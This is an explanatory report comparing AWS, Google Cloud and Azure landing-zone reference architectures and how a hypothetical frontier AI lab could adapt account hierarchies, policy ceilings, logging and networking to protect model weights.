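# Cloud landing-zone reference architectures for frontier AI: AWS, Google Cloud and Azure compared

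## What a landing zone is and what a frontier AI developer must place in one

A landing zone is the standard arrangement of accounts, policies, networks and logs that a cloud provider recommends setting up before running anything in its cloud. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure each publish one. AWS's *What is a landing zone?* describes a scalable, multi-account environment from which a company can launch its applications. Google Cloud, which also uses the name "cloud foundation", recommends building one before deploying the first enterprise workload (an application or job and the resources it uses). Microsoft's *What is an Azure landing zone?* lists eight design areas that a landing zone has to cover, including billing, identity, networking and automation.

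The providers designed their landing zones with ordinary enterprises in mind. Google Cloud suggests starting with whatever moves to the cloud most easily, such as a web application that handles more users by adding identical servers. A frontier AI developer, meaning a company that trains models at the leading edge of capability, has quite different workloads. Microsoft says AI needs no landing zone of its own because the platform can treat it as "just another workload". Google Cloud, however, says a company whose workloads have unusual scale or compliance needs may want a second landing zone, which can share identities and billing with the main one but have its own network, deployment method and policies. Microsoft's advice seems sensible for a company adding a chatbot to its products, but much less clearly so for a company that trains the underlying model.

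### Why one company runs many accounts

A small company can run everything in a single account, but this becomes riskier as the company grows, because anyone who has broad rights in the account, or steals the password of someone who does, has those rights over everything in it. All three providers therefore advise customers to spread resources over many isolation units, the containers that a cloud keeps separate by default: accounts on AWS, projects on Google Cloud and subscriptions on Azure. AWS calls the account the "foundational security boundary" of its cloud. A program in one account cannot read files in another unless someone deliberately gives it access.

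AWS makes the fullest case for using separate accounts in its guide to organizing them. A company that keeps its sensitive data in dedicated accounts can control who gets into those accounts, which is much simpler than getting thousands of fine-grained permissions right inside one shared account. It can also confine public storage to a few designated accounts and forbid it everywhere else. Separate accounts contain the damage from a misconfiguration or an intruder. Quotas, which cap how much of a service a customer may use, apply to each account separately, so a runaway test job in one account does not reduce the allowance of a live product in another.

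Landing zones also give people room to experiment. AWS describes sandbox accounts, which offer the most freedom and typically have no connection to the company's internal data, and development accounts, which have limited access to company services and can use development data. Giving people more freedom where they have less access to sensitive material suits most software companies, but AI training disrupts this arrangement.

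### How rules pass down the tree

If someone had to configure hundreds of separate units by hand, their settings would soon diverge. All three clouds let a company arrange its units in a tree. The organization is at the top and holds everything the company runs in one cloud. Grouping nodes sit between the organization and the units, and are called organizational units on AWS, folders on Google Cloud and management groups on Azure. When an administrator attaches a policy to a grouping node, every unit beneath it inherits the policy.

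Some of these policies grant access and others set limits, and the two combine in opposite ways. Grants add up, so in Google Cloud, access to a resource is the union of what its own policy grants and what the levels above it grant (*Using resource hierarchy for access control*). Someone who may administer the virtual machines in a project can administer all of them, whatever policy the owner sets on a single machine. Azure roles pass down in the same way, and Microsoft advises against giving application teams any role at the management group level because they would end up with more access than they need. A company with one very sensitive asset could therefore expose it through a broad role that someone granted near the top of the hierarchy and forgot.

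Limits differ a good deal between the clouds. On AWS the main one is the service control policy, which never grants anything and only sets a ceiling on what an account's own administrators can grant. According to AWS's *SCP evaluation*, an action needs an explicit "allow" at every level from the root of the tree down to the account, and a "deny" at any level blocks it. Write A₁ to Aₙ for the sets of actions that each level allows, and D₁ to Dₙ for the sets that each level denies. The ceiling for the account is then:

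(A₁ ∩ A₂ ∩ … ∩ Aₙ) − (D₁ ∪ D₂ ∪ … ∪ Dₙ)

AWS initially attaches an allow-everything policy at each level, so the maximum permissions start out broad. In one AWS example, the root denies the storage service S3 and a test group further down allows only S3, so the account in that group can't use any service.

AWS's *Service control policies (SCPs)* describes two gaps in the ceiling that these policies place on permissions. They do not restrict the management account, from which the company runs the whole organization, or users outside the organization who get access directly through the policy on a storage bucket (a named container for files). A developer that relied on service control policies alone to protect its models would leave both gaps open, though AWS also offers resource control policies, which address access by outsiders.

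Azure reaches a similar result with a different mechanism, Azure Policy, which checks each request to create or change a resource and can refuse it. In an example from Microsoft's *What are Azure management groups?*, a rule on a management group limits virtual machines to one region, and the owner of a subscription under that group cannot change the rule. Adding an overlapping rule can only make the restrictions stricter. In an example from Microsoft's *Azure Policy definitions effect basics*, one rule allows resources in a subscription only in the western United States, and a second rule allows them in a resource group in that subscription only in the east, so nobody can create anything in that group. To leave resources out of a rule, Microsoft recommends an exclusion for something broad and permanent, such as a test environment, and an exemption for narrow or temporary cases.

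Google Cloud's equivalent, the organization policy, is weaker by default, though a diagram of the tree would not show this. Google Cloud explains that a policy set on a lower resource replaces the inherited one unless an administrator asks for the two to merge. When lists merge, a denied value overrides an allowed one, but on/off rules never merge. So if a folder forbids the creation of service accounts (identities that programs use), a project inside it can still switch that rule off. Making that change takes the Organization Policy Administrator role, so the protection depends on who holds the role. Google Cloud also has deny policies, which restrict permissions and, as Google Cloud notes, take effect before any grant. Still, a developer that copied its AWS tree to Google Cloud node for node could easily end up with defaults that lower levels can override where it expected fixed limits.

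### The same tree under three sets of names

| Term | AWS | Google Cloud | Azure | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organization | Organization | Organization resource | Microsoft Entra tenant | The Entra tenant is mainly a directory of identities; the policy tree starts at its root management group |
| Grouping node | Organizational unit | Folder | Management group | Close in purpose, but inherited limits behave differently |
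| Isolation unit | Account | Project | Subscription | A project often holds less than an account or subscription |
| Inherited limit | Service control policy | Organization policy | Azure Policy | AWS limits actions; Azure Policy mostly checks how people configure resources |
| Top administrator | Management account | Super administrator of Google Workspace or Cloud Identity | Global Administrator | Azure and Google Cloud have no separate management account |

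An AWS account has its own users, roles and root user, while an Azure subscription has no directory of its own and relies on a single Entra tenant to check who is signing in. Microsoft's *Introduction to delegated administration and isolated environments* treats the tenant, rather than the subscription, as the security boundary for identity, and notes that Global Administrators control the subscriptions linked to it. A separate subscription therefore protects a model from mistakes made in other subscriptions, but does much less against an attacker who has taken over a Global Administrator account. Google Cloud is closer to Azure here because it ties each organization to one Google Workspace or Cloud Identity account. Google Cloud's *About resource hierarchy* explains that the account's super administrator can assign access roles by default.

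Microsoft's *Azure for Google Cloud Professionals* compares a Google Cloud project to an Azure subscription for billing and quotas, but says it functions more like a resource group, the smaller container inside a subscription. Project counts and subscription counts are therefore not directly comparable.

Microsoft uses "landing zone" both for the whole arrangement and for a single subscription within it. A "platform landing zone" holds shared services, and an "application landing zone" holds one application. AWS and Google Cloud use the term only for the whole arrangement.

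### What a landing zone adds to the tree

The tree by itself is a set of empty containers. A landing zone fills in the parts that every unit needs and that no single team should have to build, starting with a common way for staff to sign in. On AWS a service called Control Tower sets this up along with the accounts and their rules, and AWS says that it takes less than an hour. (Google Cloud warns that designing and deploying a landing zone can take several weeks. The two figures cover different work, since Control Tower applies a ready-made design.)

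A landing zone stores logs where the teams being monitored do not control them. AWS's *Setting up a landing zone* describes how Control Tower creates one account to archive logs and another for audit. Google Cloud's blueprint collects security logs from the whole organization into a central project. The network is also shared, often through a hub network that routes and inspects traffic between isolation units, offices and the internet. Google Cloud's blueprint blocks all traffic to and from the public internet until someone allows it.

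The remaining part is a controlled way to create new accounts, projects or subscriptions. By default, everyone in the company's domain can create projects in a new Google Cloud organization, and new Azure subscriptions go directly under the root management group, where rules written for particular kinds of workload do not apply. AWS provides Account Factory, a template that produces accounts with approved settings and policies already in place. Microsoft's *Subscription vending* describes a similar request process for Azure.

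The platform team is the staff who operate the landing zone, as opposed to the teams whose workloads run in it. They usually build and update it through a deployment pipeline, which is automation that applies changes from code under its own identity. Both the team and the pipeline can reach nearly everything, which is convenient for an ordinary enterprise but awkward for a company that wants very few people to have access to one particular file.

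### A hypothetical lab and its three workloads

A hypothetical lab has one large training cluster, several research teams, an evaluation team that tests models before release, and a public API through which customers send requests to its model. The model's weights are the learned values of its one trillion parameters, and anyone who has the weights can run the model without the lab.

The weights of a model with 10¹² parameters take up 2 terabytes (TB) at 2 bytes per parameter, a common precision for running a model. A checkpoint, the saved state of a training run, is larger. Training usually keeps each weight at 4 bytes, and the optimizer, the algorithm that adjusts the weights, keeps two more 4-byte values per parameter. That makes 12 bytes per parameter, or 12 TB per checkpoint. A thief could discard the optimizer's values, round the weights to 2 bytes and have a working 2 TB model, so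 every checkpoint is as sensitive as the model it contains. A lab that saves one each hour produces 288 TB of checkpoints a day.

Two terabytes of model weights can be copied over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection in about 27 minutes. Weight storage therefore needs very few readers, human or automated, and a record of every read, including legitimate ones. How few readers it should have, and how strong an attacker it should withstand, depend on the level of protection the lab is aiming for. The research institute RAND has defined a scale of such levels. Of the three workloads, weight storage seems closest to what the providers planned for. AWS recommends a dedicated account with a short list of readers for any confidential data.

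Training is harder to fit into a landing zone. A run of this size spreads the model over thousands of accelerators, the specialized chips that do the arithmetic, and they exchange partial results at every step. A slow link anywhere holds up the rest, so the accelerators have to share one very fast network. If the lab divided them among separate accounts for each research team, expensive hardware would sit idle whenever a team was between runs. Writing a 12 TB checkpoint in five minutes also requires sending 40 GB to storage every second, and any inspection point on that path would have to keep up.

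Researchers change training code daily, sometimes while a run is failing, and that code necessarily handles the model weights. Landing zones usually let people work freely in accounts without sensitive data and require review in accounts that hold it. A training cluster doesn't fit this division, because researchers need to change code freely in the same place the lab keeps its most valuable data.

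Inference, the running of a finished model to answer requests, requires the weights to be in many more places than storage does. If each accelerator has 192 GB of memory, one 2 TB copy of the weights fills at least 11 of them before any requests arrive. A popular API needs many copies, preferably in several parts of the world so that answers arrive quickly. With 20 copies in each of five regions, the lab has 200 TB of weights in the memory of machines that process text from strangers. Each of those machines, or a service acting for them, must be able to read the weights, so the list of readers grows long. Routine restarts also add many reads to the log, and a theft could go unnoticed among them.

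The evaluation team needs to test the model closely, sometimes in versions that the public never sees, but most of its tests do not require copying the weights. The lab can give the team this kind of access only if its landing zone can separate permission to query a model from permission to read its weights.

This lab has to work out which defaults in the provider's published layout it can keep, whereas an enterprise would adopt the layout and change some names.

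## AWS: separate accounts for each function, including AI

AWS bases its recommended layout on separate accounts, the strongest boundary it offers customers short of a second organization. It describes accounts as "a hard boundary" and advises companies to group them by function, compliance requirements or shared controls rather than by organization chart. Two departments that run similar internal tools can therefore sit under the same policies. The test and production versions of one product belong in different accounts, even if the same team runs both. AWS rates the risk of not separating workloads by account as high in its best-practice checklist, under *SEC01-BP01 Separate workloads using accounts*.

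AWS gives the example of a company that takes card payments. Showing an auditor one account that holds everything touching card data is far easier than picking those systems out of a shared account. The same reasoning applies to model weights. If they sit alone in an account, the list of grants into that account mostly shows who can copy the model.

Extra accounts cost little, because AWS (2025) charges for the resources a customer uses, regardless of how many accounts hold them. AWS says the right number of accounts can range from a few to thousands. Its examples of workloads are marketing websites, online shops, the servers behind mobile apps and analytics platforms.

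An account boundary does not by itself separate networks. AWS's *Organization and Account Structure* points out that the account structure concerns only the control plane (the interfaces through which people and programs create, change and delete resources and permissions), not how traffic flows. If someone connects two accounts' networks, machines in one can send data to machines in the other, even though neither account's staff can administer the other's resources.

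Each account also has a root user, its most powerful login. AWS tells customers to consider which email address they use to create an account, because that address can be used to reset the root user's password. If the account holds model weights, their security depends partly on who can read that mailbox.

### What Control Tower creates

The account where a company turns on Control Tower becomes the management account. According to AWS's *Configuring account structure and OUs*, this account handles billing for all the others, creates new accounts, manages the organizational units and their rules, and controls how staff sign in. Its administrators have great power over everything else and can enter other accounts through roles that Control Tower sets up.

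In the standard layout that AWS describes, Control Tower then adds two organizational units, called Security and Sandbox. The Security unit holds two accounts:

- The log archive account receives records from across the landing zone. Some come from CloudTrail, which logs calls to AWS's interfaces (though it logs reads of individual files only if a customer asks for that). Others come from AWS Config, which tracks how resources are set up and how their settings change.
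- The audit account is for the security and compliance teams. AWS says it provides read and write access to all accounts in the landing zone. Programs in it can review other accounts through a role that only Lambda functions, small programs that AWS runs on demand, may use.

The audit account has write access everywhere, although its name suggests read-only access. At a company guarding model weights, it deserves about as much protection as the management account.

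The Sandbox unit is optional, but if it exists, Control Tower puts the accounts it creates there by default. A new account for a sensitive project could therefore start out alongside experimental accounts unless someone places it elsewhere.

The customer has to create everything beyond this. AWS recommends an Infrastructure unit for shared services such as networking and backup, a Workloads unit for the business's own systems, and a Deployments unit for the tools that build and release software. A Policy Staging unit lets the platform team test a new rule before applying it widely. This would matter a good deal to a lab, since a mistaken "deny" could halt a training run across thousands of accelerators. A Suspended unit locks down closed accounts and those the company suspects an intruder has entered.

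AWS also suggests an Exceptions unit for accounts that need exemptions from the default workload policies. A training cluster might well end up there, because it needs unusual networking and gives researchers unusual freedom. That would put the lab's most valuable work under the rules its security team had thought about least, so giving the cluster its own unit seems better.

Control Tower's Account Factory can give each new account a private network. AWS warns that the address ranges of these networks may overlap, and overlapping networks are hard to connect. A lab that expects to link its training, storage and serving accounts should choose the address ranges itself from the start.

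### The mandatory controls

AWS calls Control Tower's rules "controls". Preventive controls block actions, detective controls report existing bad settings, and proactive controls check resources before they are created. Customers cannot switch off the mandatory controls. AWS's *Mandatory controls*, in the edition for its European Sovereign Cloud, lists 23 mandatory controls, none of them proactive.

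| Type | Applies to | Number | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preventive | Security unit | 5 | Block changes to the encryption, logging, access policy and retention settings of the log buckets, and block deletion of the buckets |
| Detective | Security unit | 3 | Report log buckets that are open to public reading or writing, and shared accounts without CloudTrail |
| Preventive | All units | 15 | Block changes to CloudTrail and AWS Config, and to the roles, functions, alerts and log settings that Control Tower has set up |

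The 15 controls contain only 11 distinct policies, because four of the controls for all units share one policy text that protects CloudTrail, and two share another that protects AWS Config.

AWS says customers cannot deactivate these controls because they protect Control Tower's own resources. They do little else, and most cover only resources that Control Tower named. If a lab keeps its weights in a bucket called "model-weights", the bucket's owner could open it to the public, and no mandatory control would block or report the change. The controls ensure that the company keeps a record of activity in its accounts, but it needs other rules to protect its data.

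Even the protection of the logs has a gap. For version 4.0 of the landing zone, AWS added a control that forbids every action on the CloudTrail log buckets except those on a list, but the list includes deleting files. Someone with enough permissions in the log archive account could therefore delete individual logs, though not the bucket that holds them. CloudTrail also writes a signed file with a hash, or fingerprint, of each log, so a check would reveal the deletion but would not recover the log. AWS lets customers lock stored files against deletion, and a lab that wants to be able to reconstruct a theft should do so.

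### Ceilings on callers and ceilings on resources

The mandatory preventive controls are all service control policies. A shortened version of the CloudTrail one looks like this:

```
{
  "Effect": "Deny",
  "Action": ["cloudtrail:StopLogging", "cloudtrail:DeleteTrail"],
  "Resource": "arn:aws:cloudtrail:*:*:trail/aws-controltower-*",
  "Condition": { "ArnNotLike": {
    "aws:PrincipalArn": "arn:aws:iam::*:role/AWSControlTowerExecution" } }
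}
```

The policy covers trails (streams of log records) whose names begin with "aws-controltower-". Nobody in the accounts under the policy can stop or delete these trails, whatever permissions an account's administrator grants. The policy does not protect trails that the company creates under other names. Its last line makes an exception for a role that Control Tower itself uses. Every mandatory preventive control contains the same exception, so anyone who can use that role is exempt from all of them.

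AWS introduced resource control policies in November 2024 to cover outsiders, whom service control policies do not restrict. A resource control policy caps what anyone can do to a resource, wherever the caller comes from. AWS (2024) gives the example of a rule that keeps everyone outside the organization away from its S3 buckets, whatever the policies on individual buckets allow. Such a rule could read:

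```
{
  "Effect": "Deny",
  "Principal": "*",
  "Action": "s3:*",
  "Resource": "*",
  "Condition": {
    "StringNotEqualsIfExists": { "aws:PrincipalOrgID": "o-examplelab" },
    "BoolIfExists": { "aws:PrincipalIsAWSService": "false" }
  }
}
```

The "principal" is the caller. The first condition matches callers whose organization ID differs from the lab's. The second exempts AWS's own services, which need access to buckets for tasks such as delivering logs. If a researcher accidentally made a checkpoint bucket public, the rule would still keep outsiders from accessing it. The rule does not stop an employee, or a thief with an employee's credentials, from reading the weights, because both count as insiders.

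A request has to pass both ceilings and also have an ordinary grant. AWS describes the result as an intersection. If S is what the service control policies allow, R what the resource control policies allow, and G what the ordinary policies on the caller and the resource grant, then the effective permissions are:

S ∩ R ∩ G

Neither ceiling covers every case, however. Service control policies do not restrict callers in the management account, and resource control policies do not protect resources in it. For a request to read a file in S3, that leaves the following:

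| Caller | File in an ordinary account | File in the management account |
|---|---|---|
| In an ordinary account of the organization | Both ceilings | Service control policies only |
| In the management account | Resource control policies only | Neither |
| Outside the organization | Resource control policies only | Neither of the lab's ceilings |

The management account is therefore the worst place in the organization to keep weights. AWS's sample layouts run no workloads there at all.

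A new landing zone does not include the rule that blocks access from outside the organization. The customer must first enable resource control policies, and the ready-made ones in Control Tower are optional (AWS, 2024). At launch, these policies covered S3, Key Management Service, Security Token Service, SQS and Secrets Manager. They did not cover the disks attached to training machines, so a lab that kept checkpoints on those disks needed other rules to protect them. AWS also limited each policy at launch to 5,120 characters, and each root, organizational unit or account to five policies. A lab can write a few broad prohibitions within those limits, but not a long list of exceptions for individual projects.

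AWS is also releasing a simpler setup to a limited number of customers, in which AWS manages both kinds of policy. This reduces the work for a small company, but a frontier lab would probably find it too restrictive because the lab needs to write prohibitions specific to its own model weights.

### What version 4.0 made optional

AWS released version 4.0 of Control Tower's landing zone on 17 November 2025. AWS (2025) announced that Control Tower would no longer require a set structure, and that customers could apply more than 750 ready-made controls to an organization they had already built. AWS acknowledges that customers who only wanted the controls previously had to set up a full landing zone, with its prescribed organizational units and services.

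According to AWS's *Key changes*, Control Tower no longer creates the Security unit or requires a company to have one. Its integrations with AWS Config, CloudTrail, AWS Backup and a set of security roles are now all optional. If a company uses the integrations, the accounts that serve them must share one parent unit, which Control Tower treats as the Security unit. When someone moves another account into that unit, Control Tower reports drift, meaning that settings differ from what it expects.

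Before this release, a company with a Control Tower landing zone almost certainly had a log archive. Now the landing zone can exist without central logs, so anyone assessing a lab's security, such as an auditor or a government partner, has to ask which integrations are on.

In version 3.3 and earlier, switching off central logging turned off the organization's CloudTrail but left the resources that Control Tower had deployed. In version 4.0, it deletes the associated resources from the logging account, including the AWS Config recorder, its delivery channel and the CloudTrail-related stack instances (resources that AWS deploys from a template). Control Tower then stops managing the account. AWS does not specify what happens to logs already in storage, so a lab should copy them somewhere safe before changing the setting.

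Central logging is also among the easier integrations to remove, because no other integration depends on it. To disable AWS Config, by contrast, a customer must first disable the security roles, central sign-in and backup integrations that depend on it. An intruder who has taken over the management account can therefore quickly stop the record of later activity. The mandatory controls do not prevent this, because the change goes through Control Tower itself. A lab needs an alert on this change that reaches people outside the platform team.

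Enabling AWS Config for the landing zone starts recording only in the accounts that serve the integrations. To cover the rest, the platform team has to enable a separate Config baseline on each organizational unit. A weights account in a unit without that baseline would have no recording from Control Tower. Since October 2025, according to AWS's release notes *January 2025 - December 2025*, customers have also been able to have Control Tower enroll accounts automatically when they move between units. With that option on, an account moved out of the registered units automatically loses its Control Tower controls, so anyone with permission to move accounts can also remove those protections.

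The new version suits a frontier developer better than the old one because the developer can arrange its units around weights, training and serving without keeping a structure it doesn't want. But the developer now has to choose protections that used to be applied automatically. Version 4.0 is the newest landing zone release listed in AWS's *Document history* (2025).

### What the Landing Zone Accelerator adds

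Control Tower builds a small core and leaves the customer to add the network, most of the security services and the remaining accounts. The Landing Zone Accelerator, open-source software from AWS, builds much of the rest from text files and configures more than 35 AWS services. AWS (2024) recommends setting up Control Tower first and adding the accelerator on top, though the software also works without Control Tower. The software is free, and AWS estimated that the services in its sample configuration cost about $430 a month in a test environment with no workloads, which is trivial for a company that rents thousands of AI chips.

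A company describes its accounts, units, network and security settings in plain-text YAML files. A deployment pipeline reads the files and changes the cloud to match them. AWS's *Included Services, Features, and Configuration References* explains, for example, that adding an entry to accounts-config.yaml starts the creation of a new account. People can read the files to see how the company has arranged its cloud, and the company can require a second person to approve every change to them.

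The default sample has a Security unit and an Infrastructure unit, with two accounts in each. Together with the management account they make up five core accounts:

| Account | Unit | Function |
|---|---|---|
| Management | None (top of the organization) | Billing, trusted administrators, the accelerator's own automation |
| Log archive | Security | Central storage of logs |
| Audit | Security | Tools for the security team |
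| Network | Infrastructure | The hub network that connects the other accounts |
| Shared services | Infrastructure | Services that several teams use |

The accelerator can build the hub network from private networks, a Transit Gateway (a router that joins many networks) and a network firewall. Workload accounts are added later, on demand, and the platform team places each in a suitable unit.

AWS also applies some settings to every new account. One blocks public access to S3, which the mandatory controls do not do for ordinary buckets. Another encrypts new disks by default with the account's own customer-managed key, a key whose use the customer controls by policy. AWS also attaches a backup policy to the whole organization. That is sensible for a business that needs to protect its records from loss, but a lab should check what the policy covers, because backing up a disk that holds model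 weights creates another copy to protect.

AWS now also offers a more demanding sample, the Universal Configuration. AWS (2025) says the configuration draws on years of work with highly regulated customers, including governments, and that companies can deploy it in hours instead of spending months on planning. A workbook shows how it helps meet the requirements of 12 frameworks, including the US rules on health data and a NATO security directive. None of the 12 was written for frontier model weights. AWS mentions generative AI only as something customers will be able to explore on this foundation.

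*LZA Configuration* (2026), from the British government project NDX:Try, documents a deployment of the Universal Configuration with seven core accounts in five organizational units. Seven main YAML files and eight service control policies define it. The project issues temporary sandbox accounts through a separate system, so it marks the sandbox units "ignore: true" and the accelerator skips them.

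A lab could use the same instruction to keep the accelerator from deploying anything into a weights account. That would reduce accidents, but it would not by itself remove any of the pipeline's permissions. In AWS's layout, the accelerator's automation runs in the management account, so anyone who can get a change into the configuration files, or take over the pipeline, can alter policies and accounts across the organization. A lab that adopts the accelerator should count the people who approve those files among those who could reach its weights.

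### The Generative AI account

AWS applies the same principle to AI, recommending that it have its own account. This advice appears in the AWS Security Reference Architecture, a set of guides on how to arrange security services across accounts. AWS presents the core guide as a starting point for every organization and adds separate guides for particular types of application, including AI.

AWS (2026) published its current AI guide in February 2026. The guide divides generative AI into infrastructure, large language models and applications, and covers only the middle layer, which gives companies access to models and tools for building with them. In practice this layer is mostly Amazon Bedrock, a service that lets customers use models from Amazon, Anthropic, OpenAI and others without running the models themselves.

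AWS's *Integrating a traditional cloud workload with Amazon Bedrock* describes a layout in which an Application account hosts the company's product and a Generative AI account hosts Bedrock. For example, an online shop might add an assistant that answers customers' questions. A customer signs in and types a question, which passes through a firewall into the Application account. The shop's program there sends the question to Bedrock over a private connection, with the customer's identity attached so that the assistant can look up only the orders this customer may see. Filters in the Generative AI account check both the question and the model's answer. CloudTrail records the call and sends the record to the log archive account.

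AWS gives its usual reasons for separating the two accounts, among them control over who reaches the sensitive data in the AI account.

In an earlier edition of the guidance, AWS placed both accounts in a dedicated organizational unit. A company that used Bedrock throughout its organization could merge the two accounts, while one with stricter needs could split the AI account by development stage, model or user group. AWS thought a single account could be enough for ready-made models, but separate accounts might be necessary for models that customers load themselves.

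The part of this design that best suits a frontier lab is the separation between calling a model and having access to its weights. The shop's program can send requests to a Bedrock model, but nobody at the shop can copy the model's weights. The hypothetical lab wants this arrangement for its evaluation team. It can put a model behind an interface in one account and let other accounts call it, but it has to build the part that Bedrock provides because the weights are its own.

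AWS's guide covers training in much less detail. The closest topic it covers is customization, in which a company adapts an existing model with its own data. AWS recommends running the customization job on a private network with no internet access, reaching the training data over private connections, and encrypting the resulting model with a customer-managed key. These recommendations also suit a lab, but they assume that Bedrock runs the whole job. When a lab trains its own model, its staff write the training code, log in to the machines and restart failed runs from checkpoints. The guide does not specify which account should hold the cluster or the checkpoints, or how a finished model should move from training to serving.

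AWS's *AI Security Scoping Matrix* sorts uses of AI into five scopes by how much of the model a company owns. Scope 5 covers companies that train a model from scratch, and AWS's example is a company that builds one for slow-motion video. For models that a company fine-tunes or trains, AWS advises classifying the model at the highest sensitivity level in its training data and letting only people cleared for that level use it.

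This rule works for a hospital that adapts a model on patient records, since the model may reveal what the records contain. It fits a frontier model badly, because a lab that trained only on public web pages could classify the model as public, although the weights may have cost a great deal to produce and may give whoever holds them dangerous abilities. The second half of the rule fails too, because a lab lets the public use its model but allows almost nobody to copy it. A lab therefore needs separate classifications for using a model and for reading its weights.

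The 2026 *AI Security Framework* from AWS says that extending a company's existing security services to AI takes "configuration changes, not architecture changes". It mentions SageMaker for companies that train their own models, and says AWS security services protect a self-hosted model in the same way as any other computing workload. Configuration changes are probably enough for the shop's assistant. The framework's worked example is a similar problem, in which an attacker hides an instruction in a chat message to get credit card numbers. AWS then goes through the defenses that might stop the attack, from the login page to a firewall that watches outgoing traffic for unusual volumes.

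That last defense would also help against someone copying 2 TB of weights, if the theft stands out from the lab's normal traffic. The others mostly check what a user asks and what the model replies, so they would do little about an engineer with a login on the training cluster who copies a checkpoint without ever sending the model a message.

The earlier AWS guidance also recommends evaluating models in a development environment, and a lab should not adopt this advice unchanged either. A company evaluating a Bedrock model there risks very little, because the weights stay with the service. A lab that moved an unreleased model into a development account for testing would put its newest weights where its controls are usually weaker. It would do better to leave the weights where they are and let the evaluation team call the model from a separate account.

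If the lab applies AWS's principle of one account per function to its own work, it will have separate accounts for weight storage, training, inference and evaluation. With the accelerator's five core accounts, that makes nine, not counting research sandboxes. Moving weights between these accounts then requires an explicit grant, which the lab can review and log. The separation protects the weights most in evaluation, where the grant can be limited to querying the model. It protects them least in training, because researchers change the training code every day and that code has to read the latest checkpoint to resume a run, so anything a researcher adds to the code can read the checkpoint too.

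## Google Cloud: folders for each deployment stage, with service perimeters

Google Cloud's default layout groups projects first by deployment stage (development, testing or production), whereas AWS groups accounts mainly by function. The layout comes from the enterprise foundations blueprint, which combines a written guide with code for Terraform, a tool that creates cloud resources from text files. Google Cloud says the blueprint supports all types of workload, from web applications to machine learning. A company can deploy the whole blueprint and then customize it, or use it to check an existing environment.

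### The case for sorting by stage

Google Cloud uses a fictitious financial technology company to argue for one folder per deployment stage. The company's developers, some of them consultants, push code all day to a development environment that consumers never see and that has looser authentication requirements. Business clients try out the company's interfaces in a testing environment. Production falls under the card industry's security rules, so the company limits access there mostly to automated deployment. Separate folders let the security team set each group of rules once and hold all production systems to the same standard.

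Google Cloud recommends this design when the stages need different policies and access roles, and advises against it when the main differences are between regions, teams or applications. A group of independent subsidiaries would instead give each subsidiary a top-level folder, and a company whose product teams set their own security rules would give each product a folder. Most organizations use different designs at different levels of the hierarchy. A frontier lab has reason to hesitate before separating folders by stage, because a checkpoint in development can be as sensitive as a model in production.

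The blueprint makes less use of the stage folders than this argument suggests. According to Google Cloud's *Deploy the blueprint*, the blueprint enforces all its organization policies at the organization level, so development, non-production and production start under the same policies. The stages do have separate networks, keys and secrets from the start. A company that wants stricter organization policies for production than for development has to write them itself.

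Some workloads will need an exception to the shared limits. For example, one limit bans creating downloadable keys for service accounts, because a leaked key can do a lot of damage, but an old server in the company's own data center may have no other way to sign in. Google Cloud advises making each exception as narrow as possible and having people with enough technical knowledge decide on it.

### How code moves toward production

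Staff have view-only access to the shared foundation, and a deployment pipeline makes the changes. The company keeps the code in a Git repository, which records every version, with one permanent branch (a parallel copy of the code) for each stage. Google Cloud's *Deployment methodology* describes how a change travels:

1. An engineer makes the change in a temporary branch and asks to merge it into the development branch. The pipeline works out what the change would do and checks the plan against a set of policies.
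2. After the merge, the pipeline applies the change to the development environment.
3. The team tests the result and asks to merge the code into the non-production branch. That merge makes the pipeline deploy the change there.
4. The team tests again and repeats the process for production.

The non-production folder contains a copy of the production environment, so a fault should show up there before it reaches customers. The pipeline builds each stage's resources from the code, so nobody has to copy a machine or a database from one stage to the next. If a plan breaks one of the policies, the pipeline deploys nothing. Google Cloud recommends that customers set their Git system to require a second person's approval, but doesn't enforce this.

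Organization-wide settings have no development copy. Google Cloud suggests testing them in a separate organization, whereas AWS recommends a Policy Staging organizational unit within the same organization.

The blueprint also gives different teams different pipelines. A central team runs the foundation pipeline, which builds the shared parts. Each business unit has an infrastructure pipeline, whose service account can deploy only to that unit's projects. The hypothetical lab could give its API group a pipeline with no rights over the training cluster. Customers have to build the third kind, the application pipeline, themselves. It releases the software.

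### The six folders and their projects

Google Cloud lists the folders and projects that the blueprint creates:

| Folder | Project | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| bootstrap | prj-b-cicd | The foundation pipeline |
| | prj-b-seed | Terraform's record of what it has built, and the service accounts the pipeline runs under |
| common | prj-c-logging | Logs from the whole organization |
| | prj-c-secrets | Passwords and similar secrets used across the organization |
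| | prj-c-kms | Encryption keys for shared services |
| | prj-c-scc | Security alerts |
| | prj-c-billing-export | Billing records |
| | prj-c-infra-pipeline | An infrastructure pipeline |
| networking | prj-net-{env}-svpc | The shared network, one project for each stage |
| | prj-net-hub | The hub network, if the company chooses to have one |
| | prj-net-interconnect | Private lines to the company's own data centers |
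| development, nonproduction, production | prj-{env}-secrets | Secrets for that stage |
| | prj-{env}-kms | Encryption keys for that stage |
| | prj-{env}-{workload} | The workloads themselves |

The landing zone has 18 projects before the first workload if the company has a single infrastructure pipeline and no hub network. The sample configuration of AWS's accelerator has five core accounts, though a Google Cloud project usually holds less than an AWS account. The seed project is the most sensitive of the 18, because its service accounts can change almost anything in the organization.

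The secrets projects let a central team manage and audit passwords, API keys and certificates. Google Cloud recommends granting access to one secret at a time, and letting the pipeline generate production secrets so that people see them only in an emergency. The key projects similarly hold customer-managed encryption keys, apart from the data they protect, for companies that don't want to rely on Google Cloud's default encryption with its own keys. An optional organization policy can require chosen types of resource to use customer-managed keys from approved projects.

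Rules set on the organization send logs from every project to prj-c-logging. Customers cannot switch off the Admin Activity logs, which record changes such as a new grant on a storage bucket. Google Cloud leaves Data Access logs, which record who read the files, off in the blueprint because their volume and cost can be high, and tells customers to turn them on where workloads handle sensitive data. A lab that deployed the blueprint unchanged would therefore know who had gained permission to read its weights, but not who had read them. Google Cloud's *Secure enterprise foundation controls for generative AI use cases* highly recommends Data Access logs for AI models.

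### How Shared VPC splits network control from workload control

A VPC, or virtual private cloud, is a company's private network inside a cloud. If each team ran its own, any team could open a path to the internet by mistake. Google Cloud's *Shared VPC* describes how one project, the host, owns the network, and other projects, called service projects, attach to it. Teams in the service projects create their own virtual machines on the host's network, while network administrators in the host project control the routes and firewalls. In the blueprint, the host projects are named prj-net-{env}-svpc.

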